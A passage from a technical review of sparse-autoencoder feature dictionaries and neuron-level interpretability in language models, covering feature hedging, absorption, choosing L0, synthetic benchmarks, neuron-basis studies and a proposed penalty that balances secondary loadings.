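3. Add its contribution to the reconstruction and subtract it from the residual.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

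In the example, the first step chooses "short" and leaves a residual of zero, so "small" never becomes active. After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the feature just chosen, so the next feature tends to explain something different.

Costa and colleagues designed the method for concepts that are perpendicular between levels of a hierarchy but may overlap within a level. The directions for "animal" and "dog" would be perpendicular, while those for "dog" and "cat" could be similar. This structure is stricter than an ordinary dictionary's between levels and looser than OrtSAE's within a level. It resembles a loading table with zeros in some blocks and free loadings in others, which is closer to Thurstone's simple structure than to the independent-clusters model.

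They tested matching pursuit on a synthetic tree of concepts, varying the similarity within levels. Of the methods compared, which included ordinary and Matryoshka dictionaries, only matching pursuit preserved the structure both within and between levels. Each further step also reduces the reconstruction error, so a user can choose the number of active features after training. They also found useful features in vision models and in a model that combines images and text.

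The synthetic tree is good evidence about overlapping directions but weaker evidence about absorption. If a dictionary already contains a merged feature for "short" and "starts with s", matching pursuit will choose it first, because it matches the activation with a strength of 1.41, against 1 for either separate feature. That leaves nothing for the letter feature to explain. The encoder cannot correct this by itself, so any protection has to come from training. But the limit on the number of steps during training still rewards using one feature to represent both properties.

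## Synthetic data in which correlated concepts mix in one feature

Most concepts lack known correct answers like those for first letters, so researchers also train dictionaries on artificial activations. They choose the concept directions and which concepts tend to occur together, then compare the learned features with those directions. In these experiments, a feature can include part of a second concept merely because the two concepts are correlated. The main cause is the reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty that causes absorption.

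### Why a feature takes in part of another concept

Suppose a feature is active at strength 1 when concept A is present and inactive otherwise. Concept B has no feature of its own. It is present in 30% of tokens with A and 10% of tokens without A. When present, A adds direction a to the activation, and B adds a perpendicular direction b.

The dictionary reconstructs a token as c + fd, where c is the constant term, d the feature's direction and f its strength. Training looks for the c and d with the smallest squared error. On tokens without A, f is zero and the reconstruction is just c, so the best c is the average of those activations, .1b. On tokens with A the reconstruction is c + d, and its best value is again the average, a + .3b. Subtracting gives

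d = (a + .3b) − .1b = a + .2b.

The secondary loading of .2 is the difference between B's frequency when A is present and its frequency when A is absent. It doesn't mean that a token contains a fifth of B, which is always either fully present or absent. If the two percentages are swapped, the direction becomes a − .2b and the constant becomes .3b. If B is equally common with and without A, the loading is zero and the constant includes all of B's average.

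If A is present in a fraction p of tokens, the mixture lowers the mean squared error by p(1 − p) × .2². For p = .25, the error falls from .1275 to .12. The gain is small, but the feature is active on the same tokens as before, so sparsity barely decreases.

### Too few features

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect in *Feature Hedging* and tested it on the smallest possible case, a dictionary with one feature and data with two perpendicular concepts. The first concept, A, was present in 25% of samples. The table compares the least-squares prediction with the trained feature.

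| Relation of B to A | B's frequency with A, without A | Predicted direction and constant | Trained dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20%, 20% | a; .2b | a; .2b |
| B only with A | 20%, 0% | a + .2b; 0 | B's share about a quarter of A's |
| Positive correlation | 20%, 10% | a + .1b; .1b | Some B, but only under a weak penalty |
| Negative correlation | 10%, 20% | a − .1b; .2b | A negative amount of B |

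In the second row, the trained encoder can also make the feature stronger when B is present. Allowing for this raises the best ratio from .20 to .24, close to the measured ratio of a quarter. The third row fits less well. The mixing disappeared when the sparsity penalty was 100 times stronger, but the derivation still predicts a loading of .1 in the feature's direction. A positive weight on B in the encoder makes the feature respond to tokens that contain only B, which a strong penalty discourages. With a negative correlation, a stronger penalty did not remove the mixing, because a negative weight never makes the feature more active.

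When the dictionary had two features, it recovered both concepts under either sign of correlation. This agrees with Dorrell's condition, which correlated concepts can meet if each still varies over its full range while the other is absent. The mixing in these cases therefore came from having too few features. Narrowing a dictionary makes hedging worse but reduces absorption, and widening it does the reverse.

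Matryoshka dictionaries face this trade-off between hedging and absorption within a single dictionary, because their smallest group of features is itself a very narrow dictionary. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two errors by adjusting the weight on that group's reconstruction loss. Hedging gives a general feature's encoder positive weights on the specific concepts and absorption gives it negative ones, so the two could cancel. With one general concept and three equally common specific ones, a loss weight of .25 produced a nearly perfect dictionary. When the specific concepts occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the general concept's samples, no single loss weight worked for all three. The best one, .17, left slight absorption of the rarest concept and slight hedging of the most common.

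On Gemma 2 2B, they gave each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. The resulting dictionaries did better on sparse probing than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka dictionaries, so the compromise has some use outside the toy data.

### Evidence of hedging in language models

A language model's true feature directions are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues looked for a side effect of mixing. If existing features contain part of a missing concept, they should lose that part when the concept gets its own feature. The researchers added 64 new features to a trained dictionary, then continued training both it and an unextended copy on the same text. They measured how much the old features' directions differed between the two versions along the new features' directions, and subtracted the same measurement along 64 random directions.

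This score was far higher for dictionaries with 4,096 features or fewer. It fell as the dictionaries grew but was still above zero at 65,536 features, the largest size tested. In a separate trial, the researchers added one feature to a dictionary of 8,192. The new feature responded to stylesheets (CSS) in web pages, and the old feature that lost the most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link such files. The theory predicts this kind of related pair, though this is only one example.

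*HiPACE* reports a median "hedge score" of only .014 for features associated with 50 families of words in Pythia 160M. The score is 1 minus the absolute cosine between a feature's encoder and decoder directions, so a low value is evidence that the two directions match. It isn't evidence against hedging, because hedging adds roughly the same secondary concept to both directions, and they can agree perfectly while both are wrong.

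### Too few active features

A dictionary can have a feature for every concept and still mix concepts if its L0 is too low. It then has to leave out some features that should be active, and the remaining active features can reduce the error by including part of the missing ones.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed that correlated concepts can mix in one feature, using synthetic data with five perpendicular concepts. Each concept was present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. The first was correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK dictionary with an L0 of 2 recovered all five concepts. With an L0 of 1.8, the features for the other four concepts each acquired a loading on the first concept, but none on one another's concepts. These loadings were positive when the correlations were .4 and negative when they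 were −.4. When the concepts were uncorrelated, the features did not mix them. Training started from the correct directions, so the loss itself moved the features away from them.

The proof explains this with a token that contains concepts i and j, both at strength 1, when only feature i can be active. Tilting feature i towards concept j by a small amount ε lowers the squared error on that token from 1 to about 1 − 2ε. On other tokens where feature i is active, the tilt raises the error by at most about 2ε². For ε = .1, the error falls by about .2 on the first kind of token and rises by at most about .02 on the others. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the total error if tokens of the first kind occur at all.

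However, the proof omits the constant term, and both strengths are positive, so it predicts a positive tilt for every such pair. It cannot explain the negative loadings or why uncorrelated concepts don't mix. The least-squares derivation explains these results better because its constant term absorbs whatever is equally common with and without concept i.

A larger experiment used 50 concepts with random correlations, of which 11 were present on average.

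| L0 of the dictionary | Learned features |
|---|---|
| 5 (too low) | All mix correlated concepts, especially the features for common ones |
| 11 (correct) | All match the true concepts |
| 18 (too high) | Some are mixtures, but many are still correct |

At an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary with the correct directions had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare dictionaries by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and on such a plot the correct dictionary would look worse than the incorrect trained one.

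The damage from a low L0 can also last. Dictionaries that began training at an L0 of 20 and moved gradually to the correct L0 of 11 still learned the right features, but those that began at 2 kept many wrong ones even though they also finished at 11.

### Finding the right L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose detecting a wrong L0 from the dictionary alone, by averaging the absolute cosine over all pairs of feature directions. If two perpendicular features each also load .2 on a third concept, their cosine rises from zero to about .2 × .2 = .04. The average should therefore be lowest when the features mix concepts least.

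In the 50-concept data, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11. With a dictionary of only 25 features, it was lowest near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common concepts present at once. Even at that L0, the features still contained parts of the concepts that had no feature of their own, so choosing the right L0 does not remove the hedging caused by having too few features.

They then trained dictionaries with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The average cosine rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best around the same level. This agreement is fairly good evidence, because the probing suite had more than 100 tasks and Chanin later found a test based on it to be the most reliable of those audited. Most public dictionaries they examined had an L0 below 100, which suggests that many of them contain such mixtures.

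The method is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding an exact value. For one Gemma layer, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range. A single L0 may also not suit every feature. At an L0 of 750, projections of activations onto the features suggested that some features had become cleaner and others more mixed. The best L0 for first letters was well below 200, which also suggests that the best L0 depends on the concept and the dictionary.

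Because the measure averages absolute cosines, secondary loadings of opposite sign still raise it. Loadings of .2 and −.2 on the same concept sum to zero, but they give the two features a cosine of −.04, which raises the average as much as .04 would. The measure would therefore penalise a dictionary with balanced secondary loadings even if all of them were real.

### Larger and harder synthetic tests

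A few perpendicular concepts poorly imitate a language model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a benchmark with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions. Two thirds of the concepts form 128 trees. Within a tree, a concept can occur only with its more general parent, and branches under the same parent never occur together. The whole set also has weaker random correlations. Some concepts are far more common than others, and each sample contains 34 on average. The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 features, because real dictionaries probably have fewer features than the network has concepts.

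No dictionary recovered the concepts cleanly. The best type, Matryoshka, detected its matching concepts with an F1 score of about .88. Supervised probes on the same activations reached .974, so the information was available but the dictionaries failed to separate it. Strengthening the random correlations generally raised the explained variance and slightly lowered the F1 scores, as expected if features use correlations to improve the reconstruction.

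The benchmark also casts doubt on matching pursuit, which had done well on a small synthetic tree. On the benchmark, matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction but poor features. As concept directions overlapped more, its explained variance rose, but its features matched the true concepts less well.

The benchmark reproduces several patterns seen in language models. For example, Matryoshka dictionaries learn better features despite worse reconstruction, and a higher L0 leads to fewer missed tokens but more false alarms. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat the benchmark as a minimum test, since a method that fails when concepts are directions is unlikely to work on a real network. The benchmark cannot measure how much mixing a real dictionary contains, because nobody knows how many concepts a language model has or how strongly they are correlated.

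Dictionaries can also fail when concepts are independent. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated 3,200 independent concepts in 100 dimensions and gave each dictionary 3,200 features and the correct L0 of 20. When all concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK matched only three concepts with a cosine above .8. With a more realistic spread of frequencies, TopK recovered 43% and three other types recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common concepts. All four explained about 71% of the variance.

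In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) used synthetic data with 256 concepts in 64 dimensions, including some parent-and-child pairs. Across 200 training runs with an L1 penalty, no dictionary recovered all the concepts, and no feature was a clean mixture of two. The typical concept had a cosine similarity of only about .5 to .7 with its closest feature, although the reconstruction was nearly perfect. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing.

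A very high L0 may be part of the explanation. With half of the pairs nested, about six concepts were present at a time, but dictionaries with 256 features had between 75 and 122 active. With more active features than dimensions, a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the directions are right. The rule that a secondary loading equals a difference in frequencies holds when a feature otherwise tracks its main concept, but it does not describe these diffuse dictionaries.

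The usual scores would not reliably reveal either problem in a language model. Korznikov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on Gemma and Llama with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. These dictionaries scored .87 for interpretability and .69 for sparse probing, compared with .90 and .72 for fully trained ones.

### Telling errors from real secondary loadings

Hedging produces secondary loadings that are artifacts of the method, whereas those in Beauducel's simulation were properties of the items. The loadings from hedging vary in sign and size with the training text, and they cancel over a block of features only if the correlations between concepts also cancel.

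Suppose a dictionary has a feature for each season but none for snow, and no token concerns two seasons. Snow appears in 40% of winter tokens, 10% of spring tokens, 10% of autumn tokens and no summer tokens. If it appears in a share q of the tokens about no season, the least-squares loadings on snow are

.40 − q, .10 − q, .10 − q and −q.

The four seasons' loadings sum to .60 − 4q, which is zero only if q = .15. If snow is rare elsewhere, say q = .02, the loadings are .38, .08, .08 and −.02, which sum to .52. Forcing the sum to zero would not correct the error, because the correct loading is zero for every season.

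However, some secondary loadings are real. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each Wikipedia passage. Each word was a known concept, so they could read its direction from the network's weights, without a dictionary. The direction for "December" overlapped with the one for "Christmas", and this helped the network because each word is evidence for the other.

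Such overlap also lets the network use smaller weights. Giving 10,000 words directions of about unit length requires a total squared length of about 10,000, while projecting the words onto the 1,000 strongest patterns of correlation requires only 1,000. Related words clustered most clearly when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights, as language-model training commonly does.

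The months are nearly balanced, because they lie around a circle, with "Christmas" near "December", and their contributions to "Christmas" cancel when all twelve are present. Real secondary loadings can therefore also follow the correlations in the data, and neither balance nor a sensible meaning shows that a loading in a dictionary is real.

Changing the text can separate real overlap in the network from mixing caused by hedging. Suppose the network's own direction for A is a + .2b. If B occurs in 30% of tokens with A and 10% of tokens without it, a dictionary with no feature for B would learn a + .4b. If B is equally common in both groups, the dictionary would learn a + .2b. The network must stay fixed in this comparison, because retraining it on the new text could also change the real overlap. Adding a feature for B should likewise remove only the part due to hedging, provided L0 is high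 enough for both features to be active together.

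## Single neurons in large language models and their secondary roles

Splitting, absorption and hedging all arise when researchers train a dictionary, so researchers can avoid them by interpreting the network's own neurons instead. Many gave up on neurons after 2023, when Bricken and colleagues could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron in their small model. In late 2026, several groups argued that giving up was premature and that most neurons in large models already have one main role.

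### Neurons as fixed axes

Each layer of a language model has a block of neurons, called an MLP, which takes in the activation and adds something to it. In most current models, each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, a gate value g and a second value u. Its strength is

a = σ(g) × u,

where σ(g) is close to zero when g is very negative and close to g when g is large. The neuron then adds a × w to the activation. The vector w differs between neurons but is the same on every token.

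The strength a can be negative because u can be. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) show that a strongly active neuron responds mainly to one input direction when a is positive and to a nearly perpendicular one when a is negative. Researchers therefore often treat the two signs, or poles, as separate units, much as Liu and Han labelled the two sides of each independent component separately.

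The activation function σ acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' axes would change what the network computes. The network therefore fixes these axes, unlike correlations among test scores, which always leave the choice of factor axes open.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give evidence that these axes are useful. They looked for circuits, meaning small sets of units that produce a given behavior, in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average values. If m is the strength of the preference, then

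faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with no units) / (m with the full model − m with no units),

where "no units" means that every unit is at its average. A perfect circuit scores 1, and the units outside it score 0 on the same formula. About 200 neurons came close to both values, which made the neuron circuits as sparse as circuits built from dictionary features.

Earlier comparisons had favored dictionaries partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output, the sum of all the a × w terms, instead of the neurons' strengths. The coordinates of that sum have no special status, and circuits built from them had to be about 100 times as large. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap between neurons and dictionaries. But subject-verb agreement is a simple behavior, and Arora and colleagues tested it with only four sentence templates.

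### The 90% estimate

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main role, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related roles, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had earlier started a project at OpenAI that in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

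The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits with a tool that evaluates the text around each activation. It depends on how weak an activation the auditor counts and how broadly they define a job. For instance, one neuron responds to the Titanic, but its weak activations include stories of other voyages and steam engines. The tool can also overstate how many unrelated jobs a neuron has. Because it used only the preceding text, it recorded unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron in places where the neuron was often predicting the word "boat". Cammarata calls the 90% a rough guide and estimates, from small samples of strong activations, that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

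Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new uses from old ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This explains why the three patterns share a neuron, but the neuron still responds to all three, so someone who used it to find mentions of home repair would also find unrelated words containing "iy".

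Cammarata's case against superposition relies heavily on image models. Across a 300-fold range of sizes of the network InceptionV1, smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. None of them seemed to mix unrelated things to save space. The increase in specificity with size resembles feature splitting, except that it occurs in the network's own neurons.

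### Counting a neuron's roles

Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire followed with a more systematic study. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Tigges and colleagues defined a neuron's roles by its connections instead of by the passages that activate it:

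1. Trace which earlier neurons drive the neuron's activation and which later neurons use its output. These form a subcircuit.
2. Cluster the neuron's subcircuits into groups, called modes.
3. Compare how much the modes matter to the model's computation.

Tigges and colleagues sorted neurons into those with a single mode, those with one mode that accounts for the vast majority of their effect, and those with several modes. Most neurons fall into the first two groups. For example, a neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic, though these too have only a few modes.

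This method identifies a neuron's modes without anyone having to decide whether two passages are about the same thing. Someone still has to choose how finely to cluster the subcircuits, and finer clusters would give the neuron more modes.

To check the roles, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using the descriptions, a second model was 95% accurate at telling passages that activate a neuron from random text. This comparison is easy because random text is seldom close to a neuron's subject. In a harder test, the model had to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulated values repaired some of the damage from removing the neuron, reaching 73% of the most that such a repair could achieve.

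Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This result concerns the tokens-by-neurons table and shows that relatively few expert neurons matter much on any one token. It does not show that each neuron has one meaning, and a neuron that is weak on one token may be essential on the next.

### What activates a neuron and what it adds

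A neuron can be active in unrelated settings and have the same effect in all of them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active in a prompt about password cracking and in one about the author of a Gospel. It adds the name "John" in both, for the program John the Ripper in the first and the evangelist in the second. An automatic description of what activates this neuron does not include the name.

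A neuron can have two large loadings in a table of neurons by input topics but only one in a table of neurons by the concepts they add. Most earlier studies of polysemantic neurons used the first kind of table. Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, used the second. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Neurons could therefore be active on unrelated inputs as often as the earlier studies found, yet rarely add unrelated concepts at the same time.

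The words "at once" also make the test easier to pass. A neuron adds w on some tokens and −w on others, but never both on the same token, and the two may represent unrelated things. A stricter definition would count a neuron with a single role for each sign as having two roles.

Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to identify the concept a neuron adds. The J-lens is a linear map that translates directions at an intermediate layer into words. Researchers compute it by averaging, over many positions in text, how small changes at that layer affect later layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions add a lot of noise to this average. If the lens misses a second concept, the neuron will seem to add fewer concepts than it does.

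Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off to see how the model recalls facts. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

### Neurons needed per token in larger models

The 2.9% figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixes the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measures how many neurons each model has to keep for each token to stay within that limit.

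| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The models in all four families are dense, meaning they have no router and use all their neurons on every token. In each family, the share of neurons needed falls as models get larger, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. The number needed still rises, because the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest.

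These counts seem to conflict with Arora and colleagues' circuits of 200 neurons because the two studies used different tests. Arora and colleagues set the other neurons to their average values and preserved only the model's preference between two forms of a verb. The LessWrong study set the other neurons to zero and required the model to predict ordinary text almost as well as before.

A model that has learned more may use more single-purpose neurons on each token, so the rise doesn't show that each neuron in a larger model has more roles. The rise does make a whole prediction harder to explain neuron by neuron, since nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for every token.

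The study also found that Goodfire's figure of 92.2% makes the model look sparser than it is. Tigges and colleagues left untouched one "shared" expert, which processes every token. With that expert's neurons included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the required share to 12%, which is still less than in any of the Gemma 3 models.

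Neurons inside experts may also look less polysemantic than they are. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that they are much less polysemantic than neurons in dense models and links this to the router, which sends each expert a restricted range of tokens. But inneratom-ai found that neurons in two other mixture-of-experts models looked almost as selective when k-means clustering, instead of the router, grouped the same tokens. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore comes from sorting the tokens before looking at the neurons. The same may not hold for the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

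### A main role with offshoots as a row of loadings

If Cammarata's account is right, a typical neuron fits Thurstone's simple structure better than it fits the independent-clusters model. In a table of neuron poles by concepts, the Titanic neuron would have a salient loading on the Titanic, small loadings on sea voyages and steam engines, and zeros almost everywhere else.

Thurstone's first rule, that every row has at least one zero, is almost impossible to break in a table with thousands of concepts. His fifth rule, that only a few rows have nonzero loadings in both of any two columns, is a better test. The columns for unrelated concepts such as the Titanic and tax law would pass, but those for the Titanic and sea voyages may share many neurons if offshoots usually go to related concepts. The secondary loadings would also be mostly positive, because a pole's offshoots are further things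 that activate it, and nothing in this account would make these loadings cancel out.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) built something close to the strict form of simple structure into their method. They recorded which neurons most influenced Llama-3.1-8B's prediction on each of ten million prompts, linked neurons that often appeared together, and divided the resulting network into groups, with each neuron in only one group in each division.

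They then looked for new prompts on which a group was both necessary and sufficient in at least one layer, meaning that removing the group changes the prediction substantially, while removing the other neurons in the same layers does not. The second removal leaves in place a few neurons that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts. The best single division had such a group for 5.7% of prompts. Pooling six divisions, which lets a neuron belong to different groups, raised the share to 10.3%, compared with 3% for random groups. Some of the gain comes from having groups of different sizes, so it is only weak evidence that neurons need more than one group. Shilov and colleagues list limiting each neuron to one group as a limitation, because a neuron may take part in several mechanisms.

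One of their groups, made up of six neurons in six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On prompts where the group passed their tests, they measured changes in the prediction by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

| Neurons kept from the group | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
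| Only the strongest | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The six neurons resemble six test items that measure the same factor. A network that detects a concept using several neurons can tolerate impure ones, just as a scale total can tolerate impure items. Some groups lack this redundancy. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Whether the small roles matter

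Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when they are strongly active, above the 97th percentile of their values or below the 3rd. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the strongest activations of neurons were about as easy to tell apart by meaning as those of learned features. Neurons did noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range of activations. If the model depended only on the strong activations, it would hardly matter that the weaker ones are harder to tell apart.

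That is too optimistic for dense models. The Gemma 3 models need between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons on each token, far more than the top and bottom 3% of activations, so they rely on many activations of middling strength, where the meanings are more mixed. The average loss may also hide larger damage on rare kinds of text.

A neuron can activate strongly in a secondary role that occurs rarely, so removing its weak activations would leave that role intact. To find out whether a secondary role matters, a researcher would have to remove the neuron only where that role is active and measure the effect there.

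Shabalin and Piotrowski report that Gemma 3 4B uses three polysemantic neurons to represent red when it translates the Russian word for the color. The layer they examined has no neuron dedicated to red. Suppose that each of the three neurons loads .6 on red and .6 on one other concept, different for each neuron. A later layer that adds them up gets 1.8 for red but only .6 for each of the other concepts, so the sum distinguishes red from the others, which no single neuron can do. If red were the secondary role of all three neurons, a table that listed only each neuron's main role would omit it.

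The text researchers test also affects how important the small roles seem. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) asked Goodfire to try patterns the model must learn within the prompt, random gibberish, "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely, and malicious prompts. A role that is rare in ordinary text may be common in such prompts, and safety researchers care most about behavior in unusual situations. Until someone runs these tests, the evidence that small roles hardly matter applies mainly to ordinary text.

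The 90% figure itself also needs an independent check. In late November, inneratom-ai announced a labelling study to test it.

### Whether researchers still need a dictionary

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders, a kind of feature dictionary that predicts an MLP's output from its input. Across 13 public transcoders, many features were near copies of single neurons, with matching input and output directions. In the later layers of Gemma 3 models, these copies made up 6% to 37% of the features but more than half of all feature activations. They also accounted for nearly all of the similarity between how the transcoder's output and the real MLP's output respond to small changes in the input.

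Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained pairs of transcoders from different random starts on one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

| Features in the transcoder | Features that recurred in the second run | Recurring features close to one neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

A transcoder with a million features thus had only about as many stable features as the layer has neuron poles (20,480). Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only the near copies correspond reliably to something in the MLP. But in the largest transcoder, about half of the stable features are not close to any single neuron. Some may represent real combinations of neurons, like the three for red, for which the transcoder did find clean features.

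Transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately than a small number of the strongest neurons did. But after Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a simple linear correction for the neurons, they preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoders did. Some of what a transcoder learns therefore improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's behavior.

Dictionaries were clearly better than single neurons at finding specific phrases. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature activated most strongly on the right phrase 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the best neuron did so 20% of the time. Few transcoder features in early layers are near copies of neurons, so a dictionary may also add more there.

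A practical advantage of neurons is that using them requires no extra training. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the model's activations steered it about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviors deliberately trained into a model.

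Researchers still need a dictionary of learned directions for the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, and no nonlinearity fixes its axes the way σ fixes the neurons' axes. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linsefors argues that superposition probably occurs in the residual stream but not among the neurons, because the residual stream has a much greater need for compression and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors also cites a decomposition of a model's weights that found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. If this is right, researchers can study MLPs through their neurons.

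## A feature dictionary with balanced secondary loadings

Researchers who train a dictionary for the residual stream could borrow a compromise from the factor analysis of questionnaires. In *Constraints for non-zero secondary loadings in confirmatory factor analysis*, Beauducel let items keep their secondary loadings but required these to cancel out within each block of items. A balanced dictionary would likewise let each feature have small loadings on concepts other than its main one, provided that these loadings cancel out across all the features with the same main concept.

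Here a loading describes how much of a concept's direction a feature's direction contains. Let sᵢ be feature i's loading on its main concept, A, and nᵢ its loading on another concept, B. The features assigned to A are balanced with respect to B if

Σ sᵢnᵢ = 0,

where the sum runs over those features. For training, this condition can become a penalty. Let f̄ᵢ be the average strength of feature i, and measure the imbalance by

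I(A, B) = Σ f̄ᵢsᵢnᵢ / Σ f̄ᵢsᵢ².

Training then minimises

‖x − b − Df‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m) + γ Σ I(A, B)²,

where the last sum runs over all ordered pairs of different concepts and γ sets the weight of the penalty. If ten equally strong features each load .8 on A and .2 on B, the imbalance is .16/.64 = .25. If five of them load −.2 on B instead, it is zero.

Training could satisfy the plain condition by shrinking the main loadings, as Beauducel warned for questionnaires. Dividing by Σ f̄ᵢsᵢ² prevents this, because halving every main loading doubles the imbalance. The formula also weights features by their average strengths because some are almost never active, whereas everyone answers every item in a questionnaire. Without these weights, a rarely active feature with loadings of .7 and −.69 would balance three frequently active features with loadings of .8 and .2, although it would cancel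 nothing on most tokens.

In a block with only one feature, the secondary loadings can balance only if they are all zero. The proposal therefore differs from the strict form only where several features share a main concept. Balance is also easier to test here than in a questionnaire, because the sparsity penalty limits the choice of axes, so imposing balance can worsen the rest of the loss.

### Sources of concepts and groups

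Whoever writes a questionnaire decides which items belong together, but the features in a dictionary don't come grouped, so someone has to supply the concepts and assign features to them.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, give a simple way to compute concept directions. They used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". To compute the direction for "the recipient is Mary", they averaged the activations over all prompts with that recipient and subtracted the average over all prompts. With these directions they could edit the names and their order in the model's internal representation. They also found that the choice of attributes mattered a great deal, so a researcher who picks the wrong concepts would balance the wrong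 set of loadings.

Averages can mix concepts that occur together. If scientific texts are mostly positive in tone, the direction for science will include some positive sentiment. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by generating sentences from a grammar that controls the correlations between concepts.

Even correct concept directions may overlap, so cosines are a poor measure of loadings. If the directions for A and B have a cosine of .3, a feature that points along A also has a cosine of .3 with B, and the penalty would push it away from the right direction. A better method is to write each feature direction as a weighted sum of the concept directions plus a remainder, and use the weights as loadings. The feature in this example then loads 1 on A and 0 on B.

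The groups could come from a method that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used in *Steering LLMs?*, based on the tags people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They measured the share of a post's tokens on which a feature was active and tested whether a high share predicted a tag such as "baseball". They kept only the 50 best matches after filtering, so most features would belong to no group, and the penalty could exclude them.

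The balance penalty requires labels, and anyone with labels for a concept can train a probe instead. Mueller and colleagues found that probes detected concepts much better than autoencoders did unless the correlation between concepts in the training data exceeded .9. The penalty is therefore worth using only if it also improves the features for unlabelled concepts.

### A version without labels

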